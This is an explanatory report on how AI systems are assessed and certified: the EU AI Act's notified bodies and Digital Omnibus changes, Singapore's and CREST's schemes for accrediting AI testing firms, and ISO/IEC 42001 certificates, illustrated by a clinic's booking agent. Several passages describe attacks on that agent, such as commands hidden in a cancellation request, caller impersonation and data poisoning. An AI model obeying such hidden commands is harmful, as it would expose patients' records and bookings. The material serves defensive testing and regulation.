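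The Act calls the developer the "provider", meaning whoever builds an AI system or has it built, then sells it or puts it to use under their own name. If the clinic with the booking agent were in Rotterdam, it would probably be a provider as well as a deployer, because it built the agent on someone else's model and runs it under its own name. An agent that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, though. The high-risk category covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and uses in eight listed areas, including biometrics, education, hiring and law enforcement.

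Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal of the European Union. The main change postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in a marked-up text.

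### How a certifier becomes a notified body

1. The certifier applies to the "notifying authority" of the member state where it is established. It describes the types of AI system it wants to assess and attaches an accreditation certificate, if it has one.
2. The authority checks the certifier against the requirements in Article 31. A member state may give this job to its national accreditation body.
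3. If the certifier passes, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited, and two months if it has proved its competence in some other way.
5. If nobody objects, the certifier can start work. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list.

Approval covers only the types of AI system named in the notification. The Omnibus added a list of codes for these types, some based on use and others on technology. A certifier of face recognition might have one code for remote biometric identification and another for systems that process images and video. AI agents come under "other emerging AI technologies".

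The European Commission's *Article 31* sets stricter independence requirements than the American laws. A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses, of that developer's competitors, and of any other company in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its top managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. They also may not do anything that might compromise their judgement, a rule that applies in particular to consultancy. California's AB 1405, by contrast, lets an auditor sell a client advice as long as it doesn't later audit its own work.

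A notified body must also have enough permanent staff who understand the relevant systems and data, keep what it learns confidential, and carry liability insurance unless its member state accepts the liability. The insurance is useful only if somebody can sue the notified body, and whether anyone could was the issue in the French breast implant case. The two proposals in Congress would have protected verifiers from most lawsuits.

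The developer still pays and can normally choose any notified body, which gives these bodies the usual incentive to be lenient. The Act limits this incentive in two ways. First, a notified body must tell the others when it refuses or withdraws a certificate, so a developer that fails with one can't hide the failure from another. Second, under a new rule, if the same company makes both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model underneath it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires, with some exceptions such as AI in regulated products. The Commission gives the work to a notified body, and the developer pays that body directly. The Omnibus doesn't specify who chooses the body, but presumably the Commission does, because the body acts on its behalf and the Commission can remove it from the job at once.

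A national authority can suspend a notified body or withdraw its approval, and the Commission can step in if the authority fails to act. A notified body that breaks the rules can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, whereas Illinois has no penalty for a careless auditor.

### Where a security vendor fits

Attacking AI systems doesn't by itself qualify a security vendor to become a notified body. A notified body judges a system against all the Act's requirements, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and the list of codes has no code for security testing.

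The vendor can still work for the developer without approval, as it does now. The developer can include the test report in the technical documentation that the notified body reads.

The vendor can also work for the notified body. If a notified body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, Annex VII of the Act requires it to carry out adequate tests itself, and for a system that takes instructions in plain language it may well want a specialist red team. Article 33 allows the notified body to subcontract this work on certain conditions. It must make sure the vendor meets the requirements of Article 31, inform the national authority, and keep records of the vendor's qualifications and work for five years after the subcontract ends. It also takes full responsibility for the vendor's work, so it can't blame the red team if it certifies a system that the red team forgot to test for hidden commands.

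A literal reading of the first condition would exclude many good red teams. A vendor that helps developers build filters for high-risk systems is involved in development, and an American vendor without a European company isn't established under the law of a member state. Authorities may be more flexible about a firm that does two weeks of supervised testing, but a vendor that wants this work should ask them before spending money to prepare for it.

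The notified body also needs the developer's consent to subcontract any work. This protects the developer's trade secrets, but it also lets the developer turn down the red team most likely to break its system. The notified body would then have to do the tests itself, find a vendor that the developer accepts, or refuse the certificate. Customers may never learn which vendor did the testing, because a notified body must publish a list of its subsidiaries but not of its subcontractors.

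The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help supervise the systems it is responsible for, so a vendor could test a system for the regulator.

### Which systems need one

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the Omnibus divide high-risk systems as follows:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose developer has fully applied the official EU standards or specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
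| Any other high-risk biometric system | A notified body |
| The same, for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A public market surveillance authority, in place of the notified body |
| System in one of the other seven listed areas | The developer |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If the clinic buys a telephone system that infers from a caller's voice whether she is panicking, the developer may need a notified body to assess it, because the Act treats emotion recognition as biometric. If the clinic also buys software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, that software's developer assesses it without one. It isn't obvious that the voice system is more dangerous. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but first it must consider how well self-assessment is working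 and whether there are enough notified bodies.

How many biometric developers will need a certifier depends on the official standards, which are late. If the standards aren't ready when the rules start, and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, every developer of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. Once the standards are published, any developer that follows them completely can do without one. Demand for certifiers could therefore be highest at the start and then fall, which would discourage them from hiring permanent teams.

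The Omnibus clarifies that manufacturers of regulated products don't need an outside assessment merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the law on the product allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can choose it, provided it has also applied official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Industrial machinery is now covered almost entirely by its own law.

### What applies in December 2026

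Nobody has to hold an AI Act certificate yet. The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 33*, but the duty to have a high-risk system assessed is among the duties legislators postponed.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies, and duties for developers of general-purpose models |
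| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

One certifier, BSI (2026), is already preparing. On 24 March it announced that the Dutch accreditation body had given it temporary accreditation to assess three types of biometric system: remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their physical or behavioural traits. The clinic's voice system would count as emotion recognition.

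Accreditation doesn't make BSI a notified body. A national authority still has to notify it, and two weeks must then pass for objections. BSI mentions neither step in its announcement. The Commission's public list is therefore the right source for counting notified bodies, not press releases about accreditation. The list also shows which activities each body may carry out.

The system has been slow to start. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming national authorities. Medtech Insight reported in *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* that some states were late in appointing the authorities that approve certifiers of AI medical devices. Legislators later cited delays in standards and in national arrangements for assessment as reasons for the postponement.

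Medical device certifiers already approved under product law can assess the AI in those devices for now, if an authority has checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The explanatory part of the Omnibus describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the AI duties for medical devices begin. A certifier that applies just before the deadline could lack approval when those duties begin.

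The postponement also leaves a large exception for older systems. If the voice system goes on the market in November 2027, its developer can keep selling the same model for years without a certificate, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Developers therefore have a reason to release systems just before the deadline, and then to put off major safety improvements that would bring those systems under the Act. The exception will probably matter less for AI than for ordinary machines, because developers who never update their software will soon have an outdated product.

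### How long a certificate lasts

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate can last up to four years for a system in one of the listed areas and up to five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it after another assessment. A system needs a new assessment before its certificate expires if it has a "substantial modification".

A change counts as substantial if the developer didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For the voice system, this would work roughly as follows:

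- The system keeps learning from new recordings within limits that the developer described in its technical documentation. It needs no new assessment.
- The developer replaces the model inside with a newer one it had never mentioned, and the system starts to misjudge elderly callers. It needs a new assessment.
- The developer adapts the system for insurers who want to spot dishonest callers. It needs a new assessment, even if the software has hardly changed, because its purpose has.

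A developer might try to avoid new assessments by putting every change it can think of on its list of planned changes. The notified body sees the list during the first assessment and should reject anything as vague as "model improvements".

A system can also become unsafe without changing, if somebody discovers a new way to attack it. The notified body must then suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. But the body can act only if it finds out about the problem, and the developer has to report a risk only after becoming aware of it. This is a good reason to keep testing a system after it goes on sale.

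Unlike California's March 2025 draft, the Act also deals with certificates from a notified body that loses its approval. The national authority must make the body suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued. The others remain valid for nine months if the authorities see no risk in the systems concerned and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Authorities can extend this period by up to a year.

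### Using a cybersecurity certificate

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must guard against poisoned training data, tampered components, attacks on confidential information, and inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes, such as the hidden commands that the vendor tried on the booking agent.

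Article 42 lets a developer show some of this with a cybersecurity certificate. Authorities must presume that a system complies with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if its certificate comes from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act and the Commission has published a reference to that scheme. The presumption applies only to what the certificate covers. If the certificate covered only the encryption and access controls on the voice system's servers, the developer would still have to prove that callers can't manipulate the model.

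The Omnibus added a reference to another route, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A system that satisfies that law is "deemed" to meet the same requirements, to the extent that the developer's declaration under it covers them. For some products, that declaration can rest on the developer's own assessment, so this route may not involve a certifier.

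The European presumption, unlike the one in California's May 2025 draft, concerns compliance with the Act, so it helps the developer with regulators and notified bodies. A national court might consider it in a negligence case, but Article 42 doesn't require the court to do so.

### What the developer and the clinic must still do

Even with a certificate, the developer signs its own declaration that the system complies with the Act, and so takes responsibility for that compliance. The CE mark is also the developer's own statement. The developer must also run a quality management system, monitor the system in use, report serious incidents, and keep its documentation for ten years. If it has reason to think that the system doesn't comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if the certificate is still valid.

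Article 26 gives the deployer separate duties. With the voice system, the clinic would have to:

- follow the developer's instructions;
- put a competent person in charge of oversight, with the training and authority to overrule the system;
- make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and representative enough;
- monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
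- tell the developer and the authorities at once about a serious incident;
- stop using the system, and report it, if there is reason to think that it poses a risk even when used as instructed.

Under the last duty, a European deployer that behaved like the fleet company in the California example would be breaking the law, even if its high-risk system had a certificate. (Cars themselves come under separate EU rules.) The duty makes it risky for a deployer to avoid monitoring its system, though it still doesn't reward thorough monitoring.

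### When the clinic becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the developer's legal role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, according to Osborne Clarke's text.

The clinic could do the first by accident if it has the voice system answer calls as "Rotterdam Clinic Assistant". It might then have to meet all the duties of a provider, including those on assessment and the declaration of conformity. A contract can divide the work differently between the clinic and the developer, so the clinic should settle this before it puts its name on the system.

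Changing a system's purpose is harder to notice. Suppose the clinic buys a finished booking assistant and later uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Emergency triage is in one of the listed areas, so the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system. Unless the software also counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the clinic could assess the system itself, though a small clinic would struggle to do this well.

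The original developer must help, and the Omnibus now specifies that this includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A security vendor hired by the clinic would find all three useful. But the developer doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many developers will surely put that prohibition in their terms. It is reasonable not to make developers support uses they have forbidden, but the clinic would then have to assess a system it can't examine properly. The safest course for the clinic is to buy a system that its developer intended for triage.

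A developer of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services. The agreement must set out what information and technical access they will provide. The rule covers a vendor whose filter is part of the system, and arguably a vendor that tests the system. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this rule or the duty to help a new provider.

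### Testing the largest models

Notified bodies assess AI systems, but the Act has no equivalent for the general-purpose models those systems are built on. Article 55 instead places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Article 55 doesn't require an outsider to do the testing, so the developer's own red team can do it.

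Developers that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to their own evaluations. The outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

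That exception is sensible while there are few good evaluators, but it is also easy to abuse. The developer decides who is qualified, and no public body accredits or registers evaluators for this purpose. A developer that advertises the job late, or offers too little access, could find no suitable candidates and then rely on the exception. The Commission would have to look at how the developer ran the search to distinguish this from a real shortage.

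The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to show compliance with Article 55 until an official standard exists, but lawmakers noted in the Official Journal of the European Union that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that hasn't signed must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, so the code is less likely to make outside evaluation compulsory.

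## Singapore and CREST: accrediting the testing firms themselves

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice decides for itself which outsiders are qualified to evaluate its model. The clinic has to make the same choice for its booking agent, but knows much less about what makes a good attacker. In 2026 the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore and CREST, the international non-profit for security firms, each opened a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems, and both have approved their first firms. The UK government had rejected accreditation in 2025 because the services to be accredited were so varied. The new schemes partly avoid that problem by covering only technical testing.

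Neither organisation is a national accreditation body like UKAS or ANAB, and each chose its own criteria.

### Singapore's programme

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. Teo said companies want to test their AI but ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Md Nur, *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*). Singapore's economic development agency expects the scheme to help companies that want outsiders to jailbreak their AI products before release (EDB, 2026).

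Applicants must sell the testing of generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software can't apply. Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm must show that:

- it is competent at the specific kinds of testing it claims to do, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models;
- it has a relevant track record and is committed to doing business in Singapore;
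- its finances are sustainable;
- it has the capacity to take on the work;
- the business it declares matches what it can actually do.

The criterion of commitment to Singapore doesn't measure skill. An excellent red team in Toronto with no plans to work in Singapore would fail it. The criterion makes sense only if the scheme is also meant to build a local industry. Md Nur describes the scheme as part of Singapore's wider effort to attract AI companies with clear rules and testing methods, because the country can't match the United States or China on computing power.

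The Foundation checks a firm's technical claims against the guidelines and says good documentation is central to the assessment. It doesn't mention an examination for the firm's testers or a trial on a sample system. It may do more than it has described, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it does.

An accredited firm may claim competence only "within a specific, documented scope and coverage of risks". A firm accredited to test chatbots for wrong answers couldn't use that accreditation to show that it knows how to hide commands in a patient's message. The clinic should therefore read the scope before hiring a firm, just as it would have to read NCC Group's laboratory schedule. The clinic also can't advertise its agent as accredited after a test, because the accreditation belongs to the testing firm.

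The Foundation warns buyers that the assessment doesn't cover some risks, including emergent risks, differences between deployments, and risks from connecting the AI to other companies' systems. It also doesn't cover changes made after the test. These exclusions are serious for the clinic, because its agent is dangerous mainly for its ability to read and change a calendar, which another company probably makes. The clinic would have to pay the tester extra to cover that connection.

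Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again and may face stricter criteria. The Foundation charges no fees, so it loses no income when it rejects an applicant. But it still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants more testing firms in the market and offers to introduce accredited ones to customers.

The programme was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. AI Verify Foundation has since announced the launch and a first batch of accredited firms, but its news summary doesn't name them. Several firms, including PwC, Ernst & Young, Resaro and Vulcan, had expressed interest in May, but they may not be among those accredited. A buyer should therefore ask the Foundation for the current list and the scope of each firm's accreditation.

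### Testing applications instead of models

Singapore watched testing firms at work for more than a year before it offered to accredit them. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) invited companies that deploy generative AI to have their applications "(not models)" tested. Between March and May 2025, the pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 deployers from 10 industries, including finance and healthcare. More than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part.

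According to IMDA, a main finding was that the risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. Testers found it hard to identify which risks and tests mattered in a particular case. A recommendation from the pilot was to involve subject experts throughout the application's life.

For example, the developer of the booking agent can test whether the agent's model gives dangerous medical advice, but can't discover that this clinic lets the agent delete a whole day's bookings. A receptionist might spot that risk sooner than a machine-learning engineer, because she knows what happens when patients arrive and their bookings have been deleted.

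The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has produced more examples. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), a Thai bank's technology company and the testing firm Vulcan tested an internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A general test of the model in English could easily miss a weakness in handling Thai written in Roman letters. Changi General Hospital and Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis, treatment and doses. The tester needs a doctor's help with this chatbot, because an incorrect dose can look plausible to anyone else.

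These cases are a good argument for testing whole applications, but the pilot wasn't designed to compare that with testing models alone. That would have required testing the underlying models separately and counting the flaws that only the application tests revealed. The deployers had also volunteered, so they may have been more careful than most.

By May 2026 the Sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors. Some involved AI agents and prompt injection, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, Resaro and Vulcan tested applications there and then expressed interest in accreditation. The Foundation may therefore have seen some applicants' real work, which should be better evidence than their paperwork, but it would have no such record for a newcomer.

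The pilot found that context matters a great deal, so it is a little odd that the programme built on this experience excludes differences between deployments. It probably does so because the Foundation can check a firm's general competence once a year, but can't check whether the firm understands every customer's business.

### CREST's two schemes

CREST was founded in 2006 and accredits firms for penetration testing and other security work. In the summer of 2026 it opened two AI schemes with confusingly similar names.

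**AI-Enabled Penetration Testing** is for security firms that use AI in their own services. Simpson (2026) announced it for CREST on 28 July. It consists of general requirements on how a firm governs, oversees and discloses its use of AI, and an annex on using AI in penetration tests. If a firm uses an AI tool to test the clinic's network, the clinic will want to know whether the tool sends patient records elsewhere and whether a person checks its findings. There is plenty of demand for such a scheme. In CREST's own research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to want more openness about it.

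**Security Testing of AI** is for firms that test AI systems, whether or not they use AI to do it. CREST launched it on 25 August (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory, tools, connections to other software, and any systems its outputs affect. For the booking agent, it would cover the calendar link, which Singapore's programme may leave out.

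Firms that apply to test AI systems must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. They don't have to be existing CREST members, according to Compare the Cloud. The requirement suits the clinic's agent, because an attacker may get in through an ordinary software fault in the calendar connection. But it could exclude a small research lab that is very good at manipulating language models but has never tested a network. Such a lab would have to partner with a conventional security firm or work without the accreditation.

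CREST accredited an initial group of ten firms for using AI in penetration testing, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) names the first four firms accredited for testing AI systems: Capture The Bug from New Zealand, Cyberis Reply and CyberLab from Britain, and Swarmnetics from Singapore.

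No firm is in both groups. If the clinic hired one of the ten because it had "CREST's AI accreditation", it would be relying on approval for a different job. The firm might still be good at attacking AI systems, but the accreditation wouldn't be evidence of that. The clinic should ask for "Security Testing of AI" by name.

### What CREST asks a firm to show

CREST's *Accreditation overview* describes the general application, which predates both AI schemes. The firm registers its interest, signs a confidentiality agreement and uploads its evidence, which includes:

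- a certificate or company letter confirming its professional indemnity insurance;
- a sample client contract;
- its rules for using contractors, with a sample of their contract;
- certificates of compliance with standards, such as ISO 27001 on information security;
- its procedures for quality and information security;
- its policies on complaints and conflicts of interest.

The firm also fills in a separate form for each kind of work. For penetration testing, CREST's *Discipline requirements* covers how the firm prepares, scopes and carries out a job, what it does after the technical work, and how it stores and destroys the client's information. The new scheme for testing AI adds the firm's technical expertise, its practitioners' competence, its tools, how it identifies risks specific to AI, and the evidence behind its conclusions.

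A member of CREST's accreditation team reviews all this and replies within six weeks. If something is wrong, the firm has 90 days to resubmit at no extra charge. CREST can choose to inspect the firm on site. A successful firm pays an annual fee, gets a certificate and a listing on CREST's website, and remains a member for one year.

Letting firms resubmit makes sense for most of these documents, since a firm that adds a proper complaints policy before resubmitting has improved. Resubmission is less reassuring for a description of how the firm attacks language models, because the firm could improve the description without improving the attacks.

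CREST doesn't require a firm's testers to pass its examinations. According to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, it considers their skills and experience, or any qualifications they hold, and tries to make sure that the team has enough suitable staff. This approach is defensible, since passing an examination in breaking into networks might be little evidence that someone can manipulate an AI booking agent. But for intelligence-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the client, CREST's requirements include certified individuals.

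Accredited firms may also use contractors if the contractors agree in writing to follow the firm's approved procedures. The testers who attack the clinic's agent may therefore not be the people whose experience CREST considered. Before signing the contract, the clinic can reduce this risk by asking who the testers will be and what AI work they have done.

After accreditation, CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) holds a firm to what it described in its application. A firm that promised a second tester would review every report would be in breach if it stopped those reviews. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, said the July scheme also comes under CREST's complaints and discipline process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. Complaints work best for failures that a client can see, such as a late report or a leaked file.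 A client usually can't see that a tester missed a flaw until somebody exploits it, and even then the client may not connect the attack to the earlier test.

### Process, skill and results

An accreditor can check a testing firm in three ways. It can check the firm's process by reading its procedures and past reports. It can check its people's skill through their experience, qualifications or an examination. Or it can check the firm's results by giving it a system with known flaws and counting how many the firm finds.

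| | AI TAP | CREST: AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | CREST: Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Operations, documentation and methods, against testing guidelines | How the firm controls and discloses its own use of AI | Methods, quality controls, tools and evidence |
| People's skill | The firm's technical competence; no individual examination mentioned | Experience or qualifications; no compulsory CREST examination | Practitioners' competence; no compulsory CREST examination |
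| Results on a known target | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only the last of these directly measures whether a firm finds flaws. Suppose an accreditor builds a copy of the booking agent and plants 20 flaws in it. One lets a caller see a stranger's appointments by claiming to be her husband, and another makes the agent obey commands hidden in a cancellation request. Two firms with equally good procedures and equally experienced staff each spend a week attacking it. One finds 16 flaws and the other finds seven. The accreditor could not have learned this from the firms' documents, because the instruction "attempt prompt injection" is the same whether or not the tester following it is inventive.

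Previous work for clients can't replace this test, because nobody knows how many flaws those clients' systems contained. A firm that found three flaws may have found all of them or a tenth of them. If a firm found nothing, the agent could be secure or the tester could be poor.

The accreditor also needs to count false alarms. Otherwise, a firm could score well by reporting everything that looked unusual, leaving its clients to work out which problems were real.

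The public descriptions of AI TAP and CREST's two AI schemes don't mention such a test. CREST emails its full standards to anyone who completes a short form, so a buyer can check them for one. CREST has some experience with practical tests. Its accreditation for vulnerability assessment, which mostly involves scanning systems for known weaknesses, includes a technical assessment of the firm's capability and use of tools. FedRAMP's proposal for cloud assessors would go further by examining each penetration tester.

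An accreditor might reasonably hesitate to do the same for AI. The target would be expensive to build and would soon go out of date as models changed. Firms that had taken the test could tell others where the flaws were, so the accreditor would need new ones each time. A firm might send its two best people to the test and its newest recruits to the clinic. The accreditor could also plant only flaws it had thought of, so the score would show little about a firm's ability to discover a new kind of attack.

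The scores would be imprecise too. If the 20 flaws are about equally hard to find, a firm that finds 16 scores 80%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. An accreditor could therefore use a test of this size to reject very weak firms, but not to rank good ones. Rejecting very weak firms would still greatly help a clinic that can't recognise them.

Checks on process are also useful, because a firm could find every planted flaw and still leave its clients' files on an unlocked laptop. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has its own scheme for penetration testing firms. The *CHECK Scheme Standard* requires them to keep a current security certificate for the relevant systems and to carry out CHECK tests regularly. The second requirement at least keeps firms in practice, but it doesn't ensure that they test well.

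The clinic can run a small version of the missing test itself. Before the vendor starts, the clinic's software supplier could plant three flaws in a test copy of the agent that contains no real patient records. A vendor that normally finds 80% of such flaws, each independently of the others, would miss all three less than 1% of the time, so a vendor that does miss all three is probably not that good. Finding all three is much weaker evidence of skill, because a vendor that normally finds only half would still do so one time in eight.

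### What accreditation changes in law

CREST and the AI Verify Foundation run voluntary schemes, and neither can give a company a defence or a presumption in court. None of the American or European laws described so far gives a developer or deployer legal protection for hiring a firm that either organisation has accredited.

A regulator or public buyer could still insist on an accredited tester, but neither organisation named one that does so when it announced its scheme. Simpson mentions regulators and procurement teams that increasingly want independent evidence about security firms' use of AI, which is not the same as requiring a particular accreditation. Some of CREST's older schemes are linked to procurement, because firms may have to give their CREST details when registering on purchasing frameworks. A vendor that hopes to sell AI testing to governments should therefore read the terms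 of each tender rather than rely on the accreditor's marketing.

Accreditation may also help a vendor under laws that don't mention it:

- In California, the public register of AI auditors will show a firm's accreditation, but a firm that sells covered audits must register even if CREST has accredited it.
- In Illinois, accreditation for testing AI applications might support an auditor's claim to be competent but wouldn't be enough, since a good test of a booking agent shows little about biological weapons.
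- In the European Union, a notified body could cite the accreditation in its records on a red team it hires, but the red team would still have to meet the AI Act's rules on independence.

Hiring an accredited firm doesn't transfer the developer's or the clinic's duties to that firm. The AI Verify Foundation says buyers remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept and for adding any safeguards they need. A developer's duties under the European and Illinois laws also don't change, however good its red team was.

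If the patient whose urgent appointment disappeared sues for negligence, the clinic can cite the accreditation as evidence that it chose its tester carefully. But she can still ask what the clinic told the firm to test, what the firm found and what the clinic did about it. If the clinic excluded the calendar connection to save money, it would struggle to argue that the accreditation had reassured it, especially since the Foundation warns buyers that such connections may need separate attention.

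The clinic may also have a claim against the tester if the tester did its job badly. CREST asks firms for proof of insurance, which makes it more likely that an accredited firm could pay. But what the firm promised to do will depend mostly on its contract with the clinic. A clinic that wants a test for hidden commands should write that into the contract, along with the version of the agent and the systems it connects to.

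## Certificates that buyers ask for: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Suppose the clinic decides to replace the agent it set up itself with a finished one that a developer has built on another company's model. Testing every candidate would cost too much, so the manager asks each developer what certificates it has. The answers will probably include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, an AIUC-1 certificate or some combination. Fieldguide, which makes AI agents for audit firms, had all three by May 2026, according to *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). None of the laws described so far requires these documents, but a customer can require them by contract.

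| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) |
| Who does the checking | A certifier | A licensed accountant | An auditor, with AIUC running the technical tests |
| Who approves the checker | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | A state licensing board | AIUC |
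| What they examine | How an organisation manages AI | Controls over a company's information systems | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Attacks on the agent | Not required | Not required | Every quarter |

### A certificate for the way a company runs its AI

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. These address risk, data quality, data protection, security, ethics and the checking of algorithms. The clinic could apply for a certificate, since the standard also covers organisations that only use AI.

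A developer chooses which of the standard's controls apply to it and records its choices in a "statement of applicability". The certificate gives the version of this statement but doesn't list the controls, so the clinic has to ask for the statement to find out which controls the certifier looked at.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. Each auditor needs:

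- education equivalent to a university degree;
- four years' work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training in auditing;
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten days or three full audits.

The audit team must also understand machine learning and bias, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the part of the management system responsible. Nobody on the team needs experience of attacking AI systems. Until the end of 2027, team leaders can substitute experience of information security audits for the AI audit experience otherwise required.

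ISO's rules on independence are stricter than California's. A certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or do the client's internal audits, even if they are called something else. It can point out a weakness but can't recommend a specific fix, whereas an auditor under California's AB 1405 has to suggest measures for each deficiency where appropriate. ISO's approach makes auditors less likely to judge their own advice the following year, but the developer has to pay someone else for help fixing weaknesses.

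An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier also may not outsource any of the work, although it can bring in individual outside experts. An EU notified body, by contrast, can subcontract tests to a red-teaming firm.

Under ISO's rule, the certifier must ask before the audit whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier can't do a proper audit without the material, the audit can't go ahead. Under AB 1405, the auditor could do the audit anyway and report what was missing. ISO's rule should prevent some certificates from being issued after inadequate audits, but the clinic may not learn what material the certifier agreed to do without.

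### Following one certificate up the chain

The manager can check a developer's certificate in three steps:

1. Read who issued it, which parts of the company it covers and when it expires.
2. Find the name of the accreditation body, then confirm with that body that the certifier's accreditation includes ISO/IEC 42001. For British accreditation, the UK government points buyers to CertCheck, a search service run by UKAS.
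3. Check that the accreditation body belongs to the international agreements now run by Global ACI.

BSI may have issued a certificate under accreditation from UKAS, ANAB or RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. Schellman was the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 (Schellman, 2026). More firms are being accredited, including the accounting firm Aprio in July (CPA Practice Advisor, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). Checking the certifier's accreditation is the most important step, because a firm without accreditation can also issue certificates against ISO/IEC 42001. Its audit may be good, but no accreditation body has checked its work.

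Even a certificate that passes all three steps is about the developer's process. Suppose the developer's policy is to try 500 hidden commands on the agent before each release, and to go ahead if fewer than 10% succeed. In June, 40 (8%) succeed, so a manager signs the form and the agent goes on sale. The certifier later finds the policy, the results and the signature in order. But if each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, an attacker who sends ten hidden commands has a 57% chance that at least one will work.

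The certifier must therefore state on the certificate that it doesn't authorise product labelling, so the developer can't label the agent itself "ISO/IEC 42001 certified".

The certificate is still useful, because a developer with a working management system has someone responsible for dealing with reported weaknesses and can produce the June results when a customer asks. The clinic should ask for them, because the 8% figure is more useful to it than the certificate.

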